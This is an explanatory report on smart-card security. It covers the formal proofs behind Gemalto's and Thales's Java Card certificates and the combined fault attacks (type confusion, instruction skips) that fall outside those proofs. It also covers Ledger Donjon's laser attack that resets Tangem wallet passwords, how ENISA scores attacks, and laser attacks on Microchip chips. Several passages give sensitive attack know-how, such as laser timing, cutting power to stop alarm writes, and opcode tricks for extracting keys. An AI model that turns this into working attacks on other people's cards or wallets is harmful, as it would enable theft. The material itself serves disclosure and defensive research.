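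*About the world-first smart card certificate with EAL7 formal assurances* (Chetali and Nguyen, 2008) describes how Gemalto proved the isolation between applications. The work began in 2002, together with the company Trusted Logic and the French research institute INRIA. Using Coq, a proof-checking program like Isabelle/HOL, the team translated the firewall objective in the security target into theorems about confidentiality and integrity. They then modelled the virtual machine at several levels of detail, from the security policy down to the high-level design, and proved that each level agreed with the one above. The work produced more than 117,000 lines of Coq and over 1,600 theorems, for about 20,000 lines of C.

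People systematically reviewed the C code against the models, a step for which the Common Criteria did not require a proof. Gemalto could have generated the C code from the model, but generated code tends to be too large and slow for a smart card, and Gemalto wanted to certify code it already had. It could also have derived a model from the C code, but the available method did not cover all of C and produced complicated models. Chetali and Nguyen list correct C code among the things the certificate covers, but this claim is weaker than the theorems because it rests partly on the review. They also report that the informal tasks were the most complex.

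The theorems apply only to applets (Java Card applications) that have passed bytecode verification. Nguyen included this condition when announcing the result to colleagues, promising safe execution of "any bytecode-verified applet", but the publicity omitted it. *Gemalto Achieves Major Breakthrough in Security Technology* (Jacob, 2007) relayed the company's announcement that each application is "completely and securely isolated from the others" and that this had been mathematically proved.

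DCSSI's report includes this condition and several others. All bytecode must be verified before loading, to ensure that each instruction is "valid at execution time". The chip must have its own security features, and the platform must help prevent anyone from bypassing or altering the security functions.

Chetali and Nguyen of Gemalto state openly that penetration tests address "robustness" against physical attacks such as fault injection, while proofs and other development evidence address "correctness" against software attacks. The laboratory, Serma Technologies, reused the vulnerability analysis from the card's ordinary EAL4+ certificate of March 2007. The year-long evaluation of the proofs therefore added much evidence about the software's logic but almost none about the card's resistance to faults.

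### Thales's proof of the C code

Thales bought Gemalto in 2019 and later used Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, to prove the isolation properties of a newer virtual machine directly on its C code. Programmers annotate each function with the conditions that must hold when it is called and those that must hold when it returns. Frama-C turns these annotations into small logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to automatic provers.

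Djoudi and Kosmatov (2024), in *Retrospective on Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C*, give a toy example, a function that stores a reference in an array. In plain words, its annotations are:

```
assumed without proof   the value to store is a valid reference or null
required at the start   the card's memory is in a consistent state
guaranteed at the end   the card's memory is in a consistent state
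guaranteed at the end   no object's header has changed
```

The label "bcv" on the first line stands for the bytecode verifier. Nguyen's condition about verified applets now appears as a line in the source code, where an evaluator can find it.

Isolation is harder to express this way because it concerns the whole program. One isolation rule, for example, is that only an object's owner may read its data. Thales wrote 50 such rules, and a Frama-C extension called MetAcsl inserted a check at every relevant memory read or write, adding about 700,000 lines of annotations. If the provers can establish every check for a rule, that rule holds throughout the program.

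| | Gemalto | Thales |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Coq | Frama-C |
| Subject of the proof | Models of the virtual machine | The C code, with some changes to suit the tools |
| C code | About 20,000 lines | About 8,000 lines |
| Written by hand for the proof | Over 117,000 lines | About 40,000 lines |
| Proved | Over 1,600 theorems | About 80,000 proof obligations |
| Highest certificate | EAL4+ with EAL7 development requirements (2007) | EAL7 (2022) |

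The number of theorems cannot be compared with the number of proof obligations, because most proof obligations are tiny. About 99% of the obligations need no human help, and a computer can recheck all of them in around five hours. Most of the human effort went into the annotations, which came to about five lines for each line of C, close to Gemalto's ratio of six.

*Vérification formelle d'une carte à puce pour une certification Critères Communs* (Djoudi, Hána and Kosmatov, 2022) reports that an earlier stage of this work, with about 50,000 proof obligations, supported an EAL6 certificate in 2021. The EAL7 certificate followed in October 2022. Its scope is narrow, as it was for MULTOS. ANSSI (2022) restricts it to the interpreter, the part of the virtual machine that executes bytecode, and the rest of the platform has the EAL6+ certificate. ANSSI also requires the authorities that verify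 new applications to follow Thales's verification guide.

Thales's method proves theorems about the C code itself, which closes the gap that Gemalto had covered with a review. The theorems still apply to the running card only if the compiler translates that code correctly and the chip executes the translation correctly.

### A fault in a type check

Before 2010, published attacks on Java Card mostly used ill-formed applications, which contain deliberate type errors. These work well on test cards, but a verifier rejects them, so an attacker has little chance of loading one onto a card in use. In a combined attack, the attacker avoids rejection by loading a well-formed application, then injects a fault while it runs so that the card executes something the verifier never approved.

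*Attacks on Java Card 3.0 Combining Fault and Logical Attacks* (Barbu, Thiebeauld and Guerin, 2010) describes a laser attack on a version of Java Card that seemed immune to ill-formed applications because its verifier runs on the card itself. According to Dubreuil, the attack targeted an instruction called `checkcast`.

This instruction exists because the verifier cannot always know which class (kind of object) a reference will lead to. A programmer may write, in effect, "treat this object as a member of class Large". The verifier accepts that line because the compiler adds a `checkcast` instruction, which checks the object's class at run time. A simplified example shows what happens when the check fails to do its job:

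1. The application creates an object of class Small, which has one field for data, and asks to treat it as an object of class Large, which has three.
2. On a working processor, `checkcast` finds that the object is not a Large and stops the operation with an error.
3. The laser disturbs this check, and the virtual machine continues as if the object had passed.
4. The application asks for the third field. The virtual machine counts forward from the start of the object and reads what it finds there.
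5. The object has only one field, so the virtual machine reads past its end, into memory that may belong to another application.

```
memory                         as Small       as Large
header (owner: this applet)    header         header
the application's own data     field 1        field 1
someone else's data            –              field 2
someone else's data            –              field 3
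```

The firewall does not stop this attack, known as type confusion, because the object's header still lists the attacker's application as the owner. The example assumes that the card stores objects from different applications side by side and does not check their size at each access. The attack is more powerful if one class has a number where the other has a reference, because the application can then write any number and use it as a reference.

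Barbu and colleagues also describe an attack that turns any method already installed on the card into malicious bytecode. Their attacks succeeded on hardware they describe in their abstract as "a recent device". That description could fit either a certified product or a development sample, so the experiment shows that the method works, but not that a particular certified card was vulnerable.

### Reading another application's key

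In *Combined Attacks and Countermeasures*, Vetillard and Ferrari (2010) used two kinds of fault to attack Java Card 2.2, an older and more common version. They worked at Trusted Labs, which helped Samsung develop its EAL7 memory unit. MasterCard sponsored the work, and a separate hardware laboratory, EDSI, injected the faults.

One fault makes the processor read a byte from memory as zero. In bytecode, zero is the instruction to do nothing, so this fault can make an instruction disappear. If the missing instruction had a value attached, the virtual machine takes that value for the next instruction. Vetillard and Ferrari wrote a method that returns a key from a list after checking that the requested position is not too high. They chose the upper limit for this check, 0x77, because the same byte is also the instruction to return a reference:

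```
what the verifier checked            what the card executed
load the requested position          load the requested position
load the number 0x77                 do nothing
compare the two and continue         0x77: return a reference
```

The attacker supplies the position as an ordinary number, and it is returned as a reference to a key. The verifier would have rejected the right-hand program, but that program was never in the card's memory.

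The firewall still blocks this forged reference from reaching a key that belongs to another application. To get past it, the team used their other fault, on the conditional jump that follows the firewall's comparison. EDSI could make the jump go the wrong way, undetected by the card, in about 10% of attempts. The complete attack disclosed another application's key in about 5% of attempts. The attacker can send a separate command for each stage, so the attack never needs two precise faults in quick succession.

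Vetillard and Ferrari do not name the card. They describe it as a common platform with a medium level of security, typical of smaller vendors, and say that it had "received many security certifications", without specifying which. They add that such a card can obtain certificates, at least private ones, by relying mainly on encryption to protect its data. The card was therefore certified in some sense, but they mention no formal proof, and nothing connects it with a proved virtual machine.

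The experiment also left out some difficult steps. The attacker must know the key's reference, which requires a copy of the card's memory or a long analysis of the application. The attacker must also get the attacking application onto the card. The one in the experiment sent a key off the card unencrypted, which Vetillard and Ferrari concede even a basic code review would catch.

### Whether the attacks refute the proofs

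It is tempting to treat these attacks as counterexamples. Gemalto proved that a verified application cannot reach another application's data, and here a verified application did just that. But the theorem has this form:

```
if    the application has passed the bytecode verifier
and   the processor executes every instruction correctly
then  the application reaches only data that the firewall permits
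```

In the combined attacks, the application had passed the verifier or could have, but the second condition did not hold. The attacks therefore do not invalidate the theorem, just as the bit flip did not invalidate the proof for Samsung's memory unit. The theorem would remain valid even if the attacks worked on Gemalto's own card.

The toy function from Thales first checks whether the firewall grants permission and returns immediately if it does not. A prover may conclude that any run reaching the later write instruction has permission, because a C program has no other way to get there. This reasoning no longer holds if an instruction skip removes the early return, because execution can then reach the write without permission.

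The attacks do contradict the unconditional promise in Gemalto's publicity. They also expose a weakness in relying on proofs for software and tests for hardware. DCSSI's condition assumes that bytecode verified before loading is still valid when it runs, and a combined attack breaks that assumption. Because the application is harmless without the fault, and the fault achieves little without an application built around it, two teams that examine them separately could both approve the card. Vetillard and Ferrari reported that few laboratories in early 2009 had either of the skills needed and that they knew of none with both.

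A sceptic could reply that a theorem about a faithful processor is of little use on a device that attackers can hold in their hands. The record of software flaws suggests otherwise. During security evaluations, Dubreuil's laboratory found several virtual machines that a fully verified application could break without any fault:

- Some allowed an application without the necessary privilege to change a PIN shared by the whole card. The firewall should have refused a type conversion and did not.
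- Some let an application write two bytes beyond its working memory. Dubreuil used this to change the record of which context was running, and then read every Java Card object on the card.
- Some misread a backward jump as a long forward one, so the card could execute code that the verifier had not checked in that context.

A proof like Thales's should expose mistakes of this kind, since each of them breaks an isolation rule on a perfectly working processor.

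The condition about the verifier can also fail without fault injection. Thales' *No code checker can't be broken* describes how Guillaume Bouffard of ANSSI and Julien Lancia of Thales spent a year feeding test inputs to Oracle's verifier and found that it accepted certain ill-formed applications. *Java Card Virtual Machine Compromising from a Bytecode Verified Applet* describes how they used one of these applications to run their own machine code on a card and copy its memory with the operating system's privileges. Oracle has since corrected the flaw. In 2025, the company Security Explorations broke into a Kigen eSIM through type confusion in its Java Card software, also without fault injection.

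### Run-time checks and their cost

The most direct defence is to repeat some of the verifier's work while the application runs. A virtual machine that does this is known as "defensive". In the Small and Large example, it could compare the position of the requested field with the object's real size and stop before reading anything. Each check takes time or memory, and a bytecode interpreter executes so many instructions that small costs add up. Vetillard and Ferrari assess several options, though without measurements:

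| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the firewall's test | Getting past the firewall with one fault | Acceptable, because the test runs only when an application uses an object |
| Check where long jumps lead | Jumping into hidden code | Lower than for all jumps, since long ones are much rarer |
| Run extra checks at "do nothing" instructions | Making an instruction disappear | Probably low, because normal applications hardly ever contain them |
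| Check every instruction as the card reads it | Changing any instruction | A significant loss of speed |

They consider a firewall that consists of a single comparison "almost impossible to protect" and suggest adding memory encryption or a hardware memory management unit. Samsung certified a unit of this kind at EAL7.

Other work looks for ways to reduce the overhead of these protections. Barbu, Duc and Hoogvorst (2011), in *Java Card Operand Stack*, compared ways to protect the memory through which instructions pass values, with particular attention to the time each takes. *Towards the Hardware Accelerated Defensive Virtual Machine* (2012) proposed hardware support for run-time checks, which are needed because verification before loading cannot catch bytecode that changes afterwards.

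Two faults within the same operation can still defeat a repeated firewall test, as they can a repeated PIN check, but they are harder to achieve than the separate faults that Vetillard and Ferrari needed. Attackers may also need less precision than designers hope. In *Java Card combined attacks with localization-agnostic fault injection*, Lancia (2012) proposed filling a card's memory with carefully arranged objects so that an error in any of many places would produce a useful type confusion, but tested the idea only in simulation.

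Fault checks make code longer and can introduce mistakes. Mostowski's *Fully Verified Java Card API Reference Implementation* describes a project that aimed to prove that application code with fault checks behaves the same as the simpler original. Such a proof shows that the checks don't change how the code behaves in normal use, but not that they stop a fault.

Laboratories can also search applications for signs of a planted attack, such as code that normal execution never reaches, odd constants or instructions that output a key. Such a search would have caught Vetillard and Ferrari's program, but they had made little effort to hide it. For applications that handle nothing sensitive, a laboratory usually gets only the bytecode and a few hours to examine it. Some of the cards Vetillard and Ferrari evaluated had defences that made combined attacks very hard. On many others, the only protections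 were the authentication required to load an application and the encryption of sensitive data.

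## The Tangem card: a laser attack on an EAL6+ chip

In July 2026, the security team Ledger Donjon published *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, which describes how a single laser pulse made a Tangem cryptocurrency wallet card accept a new password from someone who did not know the old one. Whoever sets the password can spend all the money that the card controls. The card contains Samsung's S3D232A, a chip of the S3D350A family. Vetillard and Ferrari never named the card they attacked, but anyone can buy a Tangem card and look up its chip's certificate.

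Ledger Donjon is the in-house laboratory of Ledger, a hardware wallet maker that competes with Tangem. The team had already reported two other weaknesses in Tangem's products, one in the Android app and one that helped an attacker guess a card's password. It told Tangem about the laser attack in February 2026, five months before publication.

### How the card replaces a forgotten password

A Tangem card looks like a bank card and communicates by radio with an app on the owner's phone. Its chip holds a master key and signs transactions with it, but never sends the key to the phone. To spend the money, a person needs both the card and its password.

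Tangem sells the cards in sets of two or three, which share one master key after the owner links them. An owner who forgets the password can reset it using a second card from the set. The app passes messages between the two cards until the card being reset has verified that the other belongs to the same set. The card being reset then enters a recovery state, in which it accepts a new password without the old one.

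An ordinary password change and a recovery both end with the same command. Tangem keeps the card's firmware (the software that runs on the chip) secret, so Ledger Donjon had to infer its logic from the card's behaviour. In simplified form, it seems to be this:

```
a request to set a new password arrives
if it includes the correct old password    accept
if the card is in the recovery state       accept
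otherwise                                  refuse
```

The second card and the exchange of messages serve only to put the first card into the recovery state. An attacker who can make the test for that state give the wrong result needs neither the second card nor the messages. The test has the same weakness as step 2 of the PIN check.

The firmware also let an attacker keep trying, because the command that sets a new password imposed no delay or lockout after repeated failures. Commands that check a password usually impose one or the other.

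Owners can switch off password recovery in the app, but Ledger Donjon found that the attack still worked on a card with recovery switched off. The setting apparently blocks only the command that starts a recovery. The attack does not use that command, and the test for the recovery state stays in the firmware regardless of the setting.

### Finding the right moment and place

To time the laser, the team had to find out when the card tests for the recovery state. It recorded the chip's electromagnetic radiation during two requests for a new password, one after a genuine recovery and one without. The card does the same work in both cases until it reaches the test, so the recordings matched up to that point and then diverged. A card powered by radio gives noisy recordings and runs at an irregular speed, so the team opened the card and powered the chip by wire, which also made it about five times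 faster.

Finding the right place took more searching, because Samsung does not publish the chip's layout. Pulses aimed at the memories either did nothing visible or set off the chip's fault detection, probably because error-correcting codes protect the stored data. Pulses on part of the chip's general logic made the card return error messages that this command never normally produces. Ledger Donjon thinks the laser was causing instruction skips or wrong branches, but cannot confirm this without the source code. It has not published where on the chip it aimed these pulses.

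### A defence that depended on the attacker's power supply

The chip's defences nearly stopped the search. After some pulses, the power consumption showed a short burst typical of a write to flash memory. Such a burst never occurred at that point in normal use. After a few hundred of them, the test cards permanently stopped responding.

Ledger Donjon hypothesizes that the card keeps a count in flash of detected disturbances and disables itself when the count gets too high, but it could not check this. The flash writes may instead have had another purpose and damaged the card's data or firmware. In either case, an attacker who fired the laser at random would have lost each card within minutes.

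Writing to flash takes time and power, and the attacker controls the power supply. The team monitored the chip's power consumption and cut the supply when an unexpected write began. The write never finished, so the card restarted normally. The method missed some writes, but it extended the life of a test card from a few minutes to more than a day.

If the hypothesis is right, the chip often detected the laser but lost power before it finished writing the alarm to memory. A proof that every alarm starts such a write would still hold for these cards. ANSSI lists the detectors' reaction among the four formally modelled parts of this chip family. Nothing public shows whether the model includes a loss of power during that reaction, or whether the write came from Samsung's circuits or Tangem's firmware.

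Smart card programmers know this problem from PIN checks. A well-written program subtracts a try before it compares the PIN and restores it only after a match, so cutting the power in between doesn't give the try back. Tangem could have limited failed password changes in the same way. Each laser pulse would then have used up a try even if no sensor detected it, but a clumsy or unlucky owner could also have locked the card.

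### What the attack cost

After the team had narrowed the search, the first password reset took about an hour. The team then reset the passwords of two more cards. Ledger Donjon reports that the attack succeeded on every card once it knew the settings, and that each repetition took about two hours, including preparation. Three cards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results show that the laser position and timing found on one card also work on others of the same model.

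The team puts the cost of its laboratory at about $250,000, which it considers out of reach for an individual but well within a university's budget. Preparation might take a newcomer the most effort, since the team describes its first characterisation of the chip as extensive, though it doesn't say how long this took.

Opening the card leaves obvious damage, so an attacker cannot return it without the owner noticing. But Tangem cannot fix the cards it has already sold, because their firmware does not accept updates. Tangem chose this design deliberately, and its *Security at the core* presents it as a protection because attackers cannot replace the firmware with a malicious version either. According to Ledger Donjon, every card in circulation has the flaw. Some years earlier, Dike-Ndulue's *Tangem Announces Second Successful Hardware Wallet Audit* put the number of cards produced at more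 than a million.

### What the chip's certificate covers

ANSSI (2024) certified the S3D350A family, which includes the S3D232A, at EAL6+ in May 2024. According to its report, the chip is unusable until someone adds an application, and the evaluation did not cover that application. As with the EAL7 memory unit, ANSSI warns that it could assess the chip only against highly generic attacks. It adds that only an evaluation of the complete product can establish how secure that product is.

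This limit comes from what counts as an attack. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency's current rules for scoring attacks, evaluators should show that an attack reaches something the product has to protect. A chip without an application has no wallet for a skipped instruction to open. The laboratory may observe that a laser can disturb the processor, but it cannot know that a customer will later protect a wallet with a single jump instruction.

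Chip makers and laboratories therefore pass their findings on to the software developers. For the S3D350A family, ANSSI lists a security application note from Samsung and a special report by CEA-Leti for use in composite evaluations. ANSSI tells the chip's users to follow the guidance.

Deciding who was at fault is harder. The processor executed a program wrongly, and the chip's security target requires it to operate correctly under any conditions that its detectors do not flag. On that reading, the chip did not meet its security target. Samsung could answer that the software must provide some of the protection. An outsider would need to compare Samsung's application note with Tangem's firmware to settle the matter, and both are confidential.

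The attack does not contradict the chip's formal proofs, because none of the four modelled parts covers whether an application performs its own checks.

### Whether anyone evaluated the whole card

A composite evaluation is meant to cover a chip and its software in combination. According to ENISA, the second laboratory takes the chip's properties from the first evaluation's documents and then attacks the two together. At AVA_VAN.5, this testing takes about one to three person-months, compared with about three for a new chip.

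Unlike Ledger Donjon, the laboratory can ask for "open samples", chips on which it may run its own test programs without the product's software defences. ENISA gives the example of a light attack on a product that disables itself when it detects an attack. Evaluators could ruin many samples before they found a weak spot. On an open sample they can find the spot quickly, then attack the same spot on the real product. They also see the source code, so they would not have had to guess that a test for the recovery state existed.

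There is no public sign that Tangem's firmware ever went through such an evaluation. Tangem has commissioned several audits, which looked at other things:

- In 2018, the security company Kudelski examined the source code of the card. Kudelski Security's *Audit of Tangem’s smartcard wallet code* (2018) states that the auditors did not assess physical attacks, and refers to the protection that the EAL6+ components provide. Kudelski did not publish the full report because it quotes proprietary code.
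- Riscure, a laboratory that specialises in chips and embedded software, later examined the source code and architecture and tested the commands available over the radio interface. Dike-Ndulue's announcement mentions protection against side-channel attacks but not against fault injection.
- In late 2025, the company Cure53 audited the phone apps and the software kits for developers, as Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, in *Independent Security Audit of the Tangem Mobile Wallet*, describe.

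Tangem's list of audits does not include a Common Criteria evaluation. An unsigned web page, *EAL5+ vs EAL6+*, states that the firmware never had one, but the page promotes a rival card and is weak evidence by itself. The omission from Tangem's list is stronger evidence, because Tangem advertises the chip's certificate and would have good reason to advertise one for the whole card.

Other card makers have the complete product evaluated. Germany's certification body, BSI, certified Eviden's card for electronic passports and signatures together with its operating system and application (BSI, 2026). That card has only EAL4+, two levels below Samsung's chip, but the "+" includes AVA_VAN.5. A buyer comparing EAL numbers might prefer the wallet, although the passport card is the one whose software a laboratory has attacked along with the chip.

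A competent laboratory would probably have noticed Tangem's weakness. ENISA requires evaluators to consider at least the attacks in its catalogue, which includes skipped instructions and inverted tests, and a password reset is an obvious target. But the card would not automatically have failed the evaluation, because the laboratory would first have had to score the attack.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, may make it harder to certify only the chip, because it applies to the full product over its whole life. In a webinar on smart cards, CEN-CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, warned manufacturers that a certificate may cover only part of the product. CEN's *prEN 18330* (2026) is a draft standard for the application layer of smart cards, where Ledger Donjon found the single check.

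### How evaluators score an attack

ENISA's scale divides an attack into two phases. "Identification" covers all the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds, and "exploitation" means repeating it on another card. ENISA assumes that a different attacker does the repeating, with complete instructions from the first, but concedes that this is a worst case because rival criminal groups might not share what they know.

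The laboratory gives points for each phase and adds them together. The harder the attack, the more points it gets:

| Factor | First discovery | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 7 (experts in several fields) | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 9 (known to a few people at the developer) | 0 to 5 |
| Number of samples | 0 (under 10) to 3 (over 100) | 0 to 6 |
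| Equipment | 0 (none) to 7 (several kinds of bespoke equipment) | 0 to 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | 0 (not needed) to 9 (under the strictest control) | Not allowed |

If any step is "not practical", the attack counts as beyond even a highly capable attacker, whatever the other points.

Work the attacker must repeat on every new card scores more points than work done only once. More than a month of effort scores 5 points in the discovery phase, but 8 if each repetition takes that long. This makes sense for a product sold in large numbers, since the repeated effort protects every card separately.

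The total determines how strong an attacker the product resists. A total of 31 or more means it resists attackers with "high" potential, as AVA_VAN.5 requires. A total of 25 to 30 means "moderate", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.4. Totals of 21 to 24 are rated "enhanced-basic", 16 to 20 are rated "basic", and anything below 16 gets no rating. A product therefore fails AVA_VAN.5 if any successful attack scores below 31.

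### An illustrative score for the Tangem attack

No certification body has published a score for this attack. The figures below are an estimate based on Ledger Donjon's account, and they treat the complete card as the product:

| Factor | First discovery | Repetition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 | Assumed to be over a month, then about two hours |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert, then a trained operator with instructions |
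| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | The team had no confidential documents |
| Number of samples | 0 | 0 | Assumed to be under ten |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | A laser bench, plus one extra point for separate measuring equipment in the first phase |
| Open samples | 0 | – | The team used ordinary cards |
| Total | 14 | 9 | 23 together |

With 23 points, the card would resist attackers of "enhanced-basic" potential. It would fail at AVA_VAN.5 and also at AVA_VAN.4.

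Several of these entries are debatable. The time for the first phase is a guess, but Dike-Ndulue estimates in *Who Can Hack a Secure Element* that published attacks of this kind take months of preparation per type of chip. If the team needed less than a month and the laboratory did not award the extra point for measuring equipment, the total falls to 20.

A developer who wanted the certificate would argue for a higher score. The attack combined chip preparation, side-channel measurement and laser work, so the first phase might require experts in several fields (7 points instead of 5). Repeating the attack might still require an expert (4 instead of 2) and score one more point for equipment. The team might also have used up more than ten cards, which would add another point. These changes would bring the total to 29, still two short of what AVA_VAN.5 requires.

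The card would gain the missing two points and pass with a total of 31 if the certification body classed the equipment as "bespoke" in both phases. That is possible but unlikely under ENISA's rules. The bespoke class starts at €200,000, but ENISA applies this limit to each tool separately, so a budget of $250,000 isn't enough by itself to qualify. ENISA lists even a high-end laser workstation as "specialised", the class below, and considers benches for side-channel and fault attacks too similar to count together as bespoke.

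The scale gives no points for damage to the card, because simple preparation of a chip's package scores zero. It also excludes how much money an attacker might gain, but it accounts for real-world time limits. In ENISA's example, a card's keys stop working within days after someone reports it lost, so a week-long attack would be impractical. Nobody can block a cryptocurrency key this way, but a Tangem owner can use another card from the set to move the money elsewhere. Because a prepared attacker needs only two hours, the owner would have to notice the loss very quickly.

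### Ledger's reading

Ledger Donjon mostly blames Tangem's firmware. It calls Samsung's countermeasures "formidable" but argues that a single conditional check in the firmware was enough to undo them. The experiment shows only that one fault was enough. The same fault might also have disabled a second check, though a single check is the simpler explanation.

The three changes the team suggests for future firmware include testing for the recovery state at several separate points, so that an attacker needs several faults, and storing the state as a long pattern instead of a single bit. If "yes" and "no" differ in many bits, one flipped bit produces a value that means neither, and the program can raise an alarm. The long pattern would help against an attacker who changes the stored value, but it would do little against a skipped jump, which is closer to what Ledger Donjon thinks happened. If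 the jump is skipped, the program ignores the result of the comparison, even when that result is correct.

The last suggestion is for the command itself to check whether the owner has switched recovery off. This would give attackers a second obstacle on the cards of careful owners, and the setting would do what its name implies. None of these changes can help cards already sold.

### Tangem's reply

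Tangem responded on the day of publication. In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Nilov complains that the report leaves out key details but does not deny that the attack works. The company mainly argues that the risk to ordinary users is "virtually non-existent", since the attacker needs the card, an expensive laboratory and rare skills. According to The Hacker News, Tangem also points out that a card shows neither its owner's name nor its balance, so a thief can't tell whether it is worth attacking.

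This argument is strong for a card lost on a train, but weaker if the owner is known to be wealthy or the police have seized the card. The price of the laboratory also matters less after the first card. Ledger Donjon's results suggest that an attacker can spread it over several cards and does not have to tune the laser afresh for each chip. Dike-Ndulue claims the opposite in *Laser Fault Injection (LFI) Attacks Against Secure Elements*, an article on Tangem's website. Spread over 50 cards, a $250,000 laboratory costs $5,000 per card. Each card also takes two hours of work and a share of the preparation. An attacker who already has access to a laboratory would pay less.

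Nilov also says that nobody is known to have lost money to a laser attack on a hardware wallet. Other kinds of theft are certainly more common, and a wallet with a good chip can still have other weaknesses. Zetter (2026) reports in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* that thieves took around $102 million in October 2026 with the help of hidden implants in Ledger's own wallets. Still, the password is meant to protect a lost or stolen card, and this attack defeats that protection.

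According to Nilov, Tangem made the card's firmware more tolerant of alarms because an owner might lose money for good if the card erased its keys after a false alarm. Many wallets can safely destroy their keys at the first sign of a laser because they give the owner a seed phrase, a written list of words from which a new device can restore the keys. Most Tangem customers choose not to have one, because thieves often steal money by finding seed phrases or tricking people into revealing them.

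Tangem's design makes this trade-off less severe. Owners normally have two or three cards with the same key, so losing one card to a false alarm would leave at least one more. The firmware could also use a milder response than destroying keys, such as a growing delay after each alarm or failed password change. Nilov does not discuss these options.

In a post quoted in The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026), Tangem noted that Ledger Donjon belongs to "one of our largest competitors". That is a good reason to be careful with Ledger's choice of target and its emphasis, but it gives little reason to doubt the central result, because Tangem has the source code and could have pointed out an error. Ledger Donjon was also fairly open about the attack's limits, including its cost and the visible damage.

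Samsung does not appear to have commented publicly. A comment would be useful because Samsung knows what guidance it gave Tangem and whether the writes to flash came from the chip.

### Why few attacks on certified chips become public

Public attacks on certified chips are rare, and Tangem treats this as a sign of strength. The earlier laser attacks that Dike-Ndulue describes were on two Microchip security chips, neither of which had a Common Criteria certificate. Good engineering partly explains the rarity. In an interview with Dike-Ndulue for *How Hard Is It to Hack a Secure Chip?*, Skorobogatov estimates that reverse-engineering such a chip can take months or years. According to the same article, a professional laser station costs $150,000 to $500,000 and an advanced ion-beam system costs over $1 million.

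But Skorobogatov also says that "large teams of experts within specialized companies and government labs" have broken chips at EAL5 and even EAL6. Such teams have little reason to publish. A government laboratory, for example, could no longer open suspects' devices if the manufacturer learned of the flaw and fixed it. The lack of known thefts by laser is therefore weak evidence about what well-funded attackers can do.

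Manufacturers usually supply secure elements and their manuals only under a non-disclosure agreement, which can forbid the customer to discuss the manuals' contents. This makes it hard for researchers who want to publish to get started. *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, by Hériveaux of Ledger Donjon, notes that one of the Microchip chips was available without such an agreement, which made it much easier to study. For the Samsung chip, the team had no manual, layout or firmware and had to work out everything from measurements.

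The laboratories that test these chips can tell the public little about their attacks. ANSSI publishes a short certification report, but only the parties involved receive the full account of CEA-Leti's tests. ENISA describes each kind of attack only in general terms and refers laboratories to the certification bodies for details and scored examples. The details are kept secret because a full report would give attackers the instructions they are assumed to have under the scoring rules. As a result, buyers cannot find out how close a certified chip came to failing, or which attack came closest to succeeding.

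The best-known physical attack on a certified chip before this one dates from 2010, when Christopher Tarnovsky spent months attacking an EAL4+ certified Infineon chip used in computers and satellite television cards. He dissolved its package, rewired its circuits with an ion beam and read its signals with fine needles.

Some certified chips have failed without anyone disturbing or opening them. In 2017, researchers published ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's key generation that let an attacker compute many private RSA keys from the public keys alone. Estonia had to replace the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. In 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that exploits a timing flaw to recover signature keys from the electromagnetic radiation of Infineon chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years.

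## Microchip ATECC and TROPIC01: what additional checks and faults change

Between 2020 and 2026, Ledger Donjon broke protections on three generations of a Microchip security chip, on a chip from Analog Devices, and on TROPIC01, a secure element with a largely public design. Microchip and Tropic Square responded with new defences, and Donjon attacked again, which gives some idea of how much harder an extra check makes an attack. Hériveaux knew of no public certificate of attack resistance for the oldest of these chips, the ATECC508A, and the published accounts of the other attacks mention neither a certificate nor a formal proof. Unlike the laser attack on the EAL6+ chip in the Tangem card, these attacks are therefore not evidence about certificates, and they don't test a proof.

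### Three generations of a Microchip chip

The ATECC508A is a small chip that stores secrets for another processor. It keeps them in "slots", and one bit in a slot's settings marks the content as secret, so the chip should never output it. Coinkite's Coldcard Mk2 hardware wallet stored a hash of the owner's PIN (a fixed-length value computed from the PIN) in such a slot. Anyone with this hash and another secret that the wallet's weaker main processor also held could access the owner's money.

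The chip generates its own clock and regulates its own voltage. Hériveaux tried voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses without success, but the chip had no countermeasures against lasers. Hériveaux guessed that a single conditional jump decided whether a slot could be read, and timed the laser by comparing the chip's power consumption during a permitted read and a forbidden one. Ledger Donjon later used recordings from the Tangem card in a similar way.

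An automated campaign then made 343,617 attempts in about a day. In 1,546 of them the chip reported success and returned data, but none of the data matched the test secret. The laser had probably made the chip run its key-generation command, which replaced the secret with a random key. Some of the later reads did return the slot's actual content, but the slot no longer held the secret. After finding settings that mostly avoided this, Hériveaux read the secret from a fresh chip in under two minutes. Finding the vulnerability had taken less than a month and destroyed two chips. The attack did not work on slots that hold elliptic-curve private keys, which most customers use the chip to store.

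Microchip replaced the chip with the ATECC608A, and the old attack stopped working. *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* reports no visible difference in the silicon, so Microchip had probably changed only the built-in program. The new attack began with a self-test that the chip runs when it wakes up. The chip reads its settings and compares them with a checksum, probably to detect someone erasing them with ultraviolet light. Laser pulses made this test fail at regular intervals, except when the chip was reading a byte that was already zero. The laser was evidently turning bytes into zeros as the chip read them from memory.

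This gave Hériveaux a precise fault model, in which a secret slot looks public if its settings read as zero. But the new program checked the settings twice, and it also read the data twice and compared the copies. Hériveaux first got past these checks with four faults in one command, but the chip returned the data encrypted. Two of the faults had made the chip skip the decryption that it applies only to secret slots. Without them, the chip returned the secret unencrypted, and the remaining two faults succeeded together in 93.7% of attempts.

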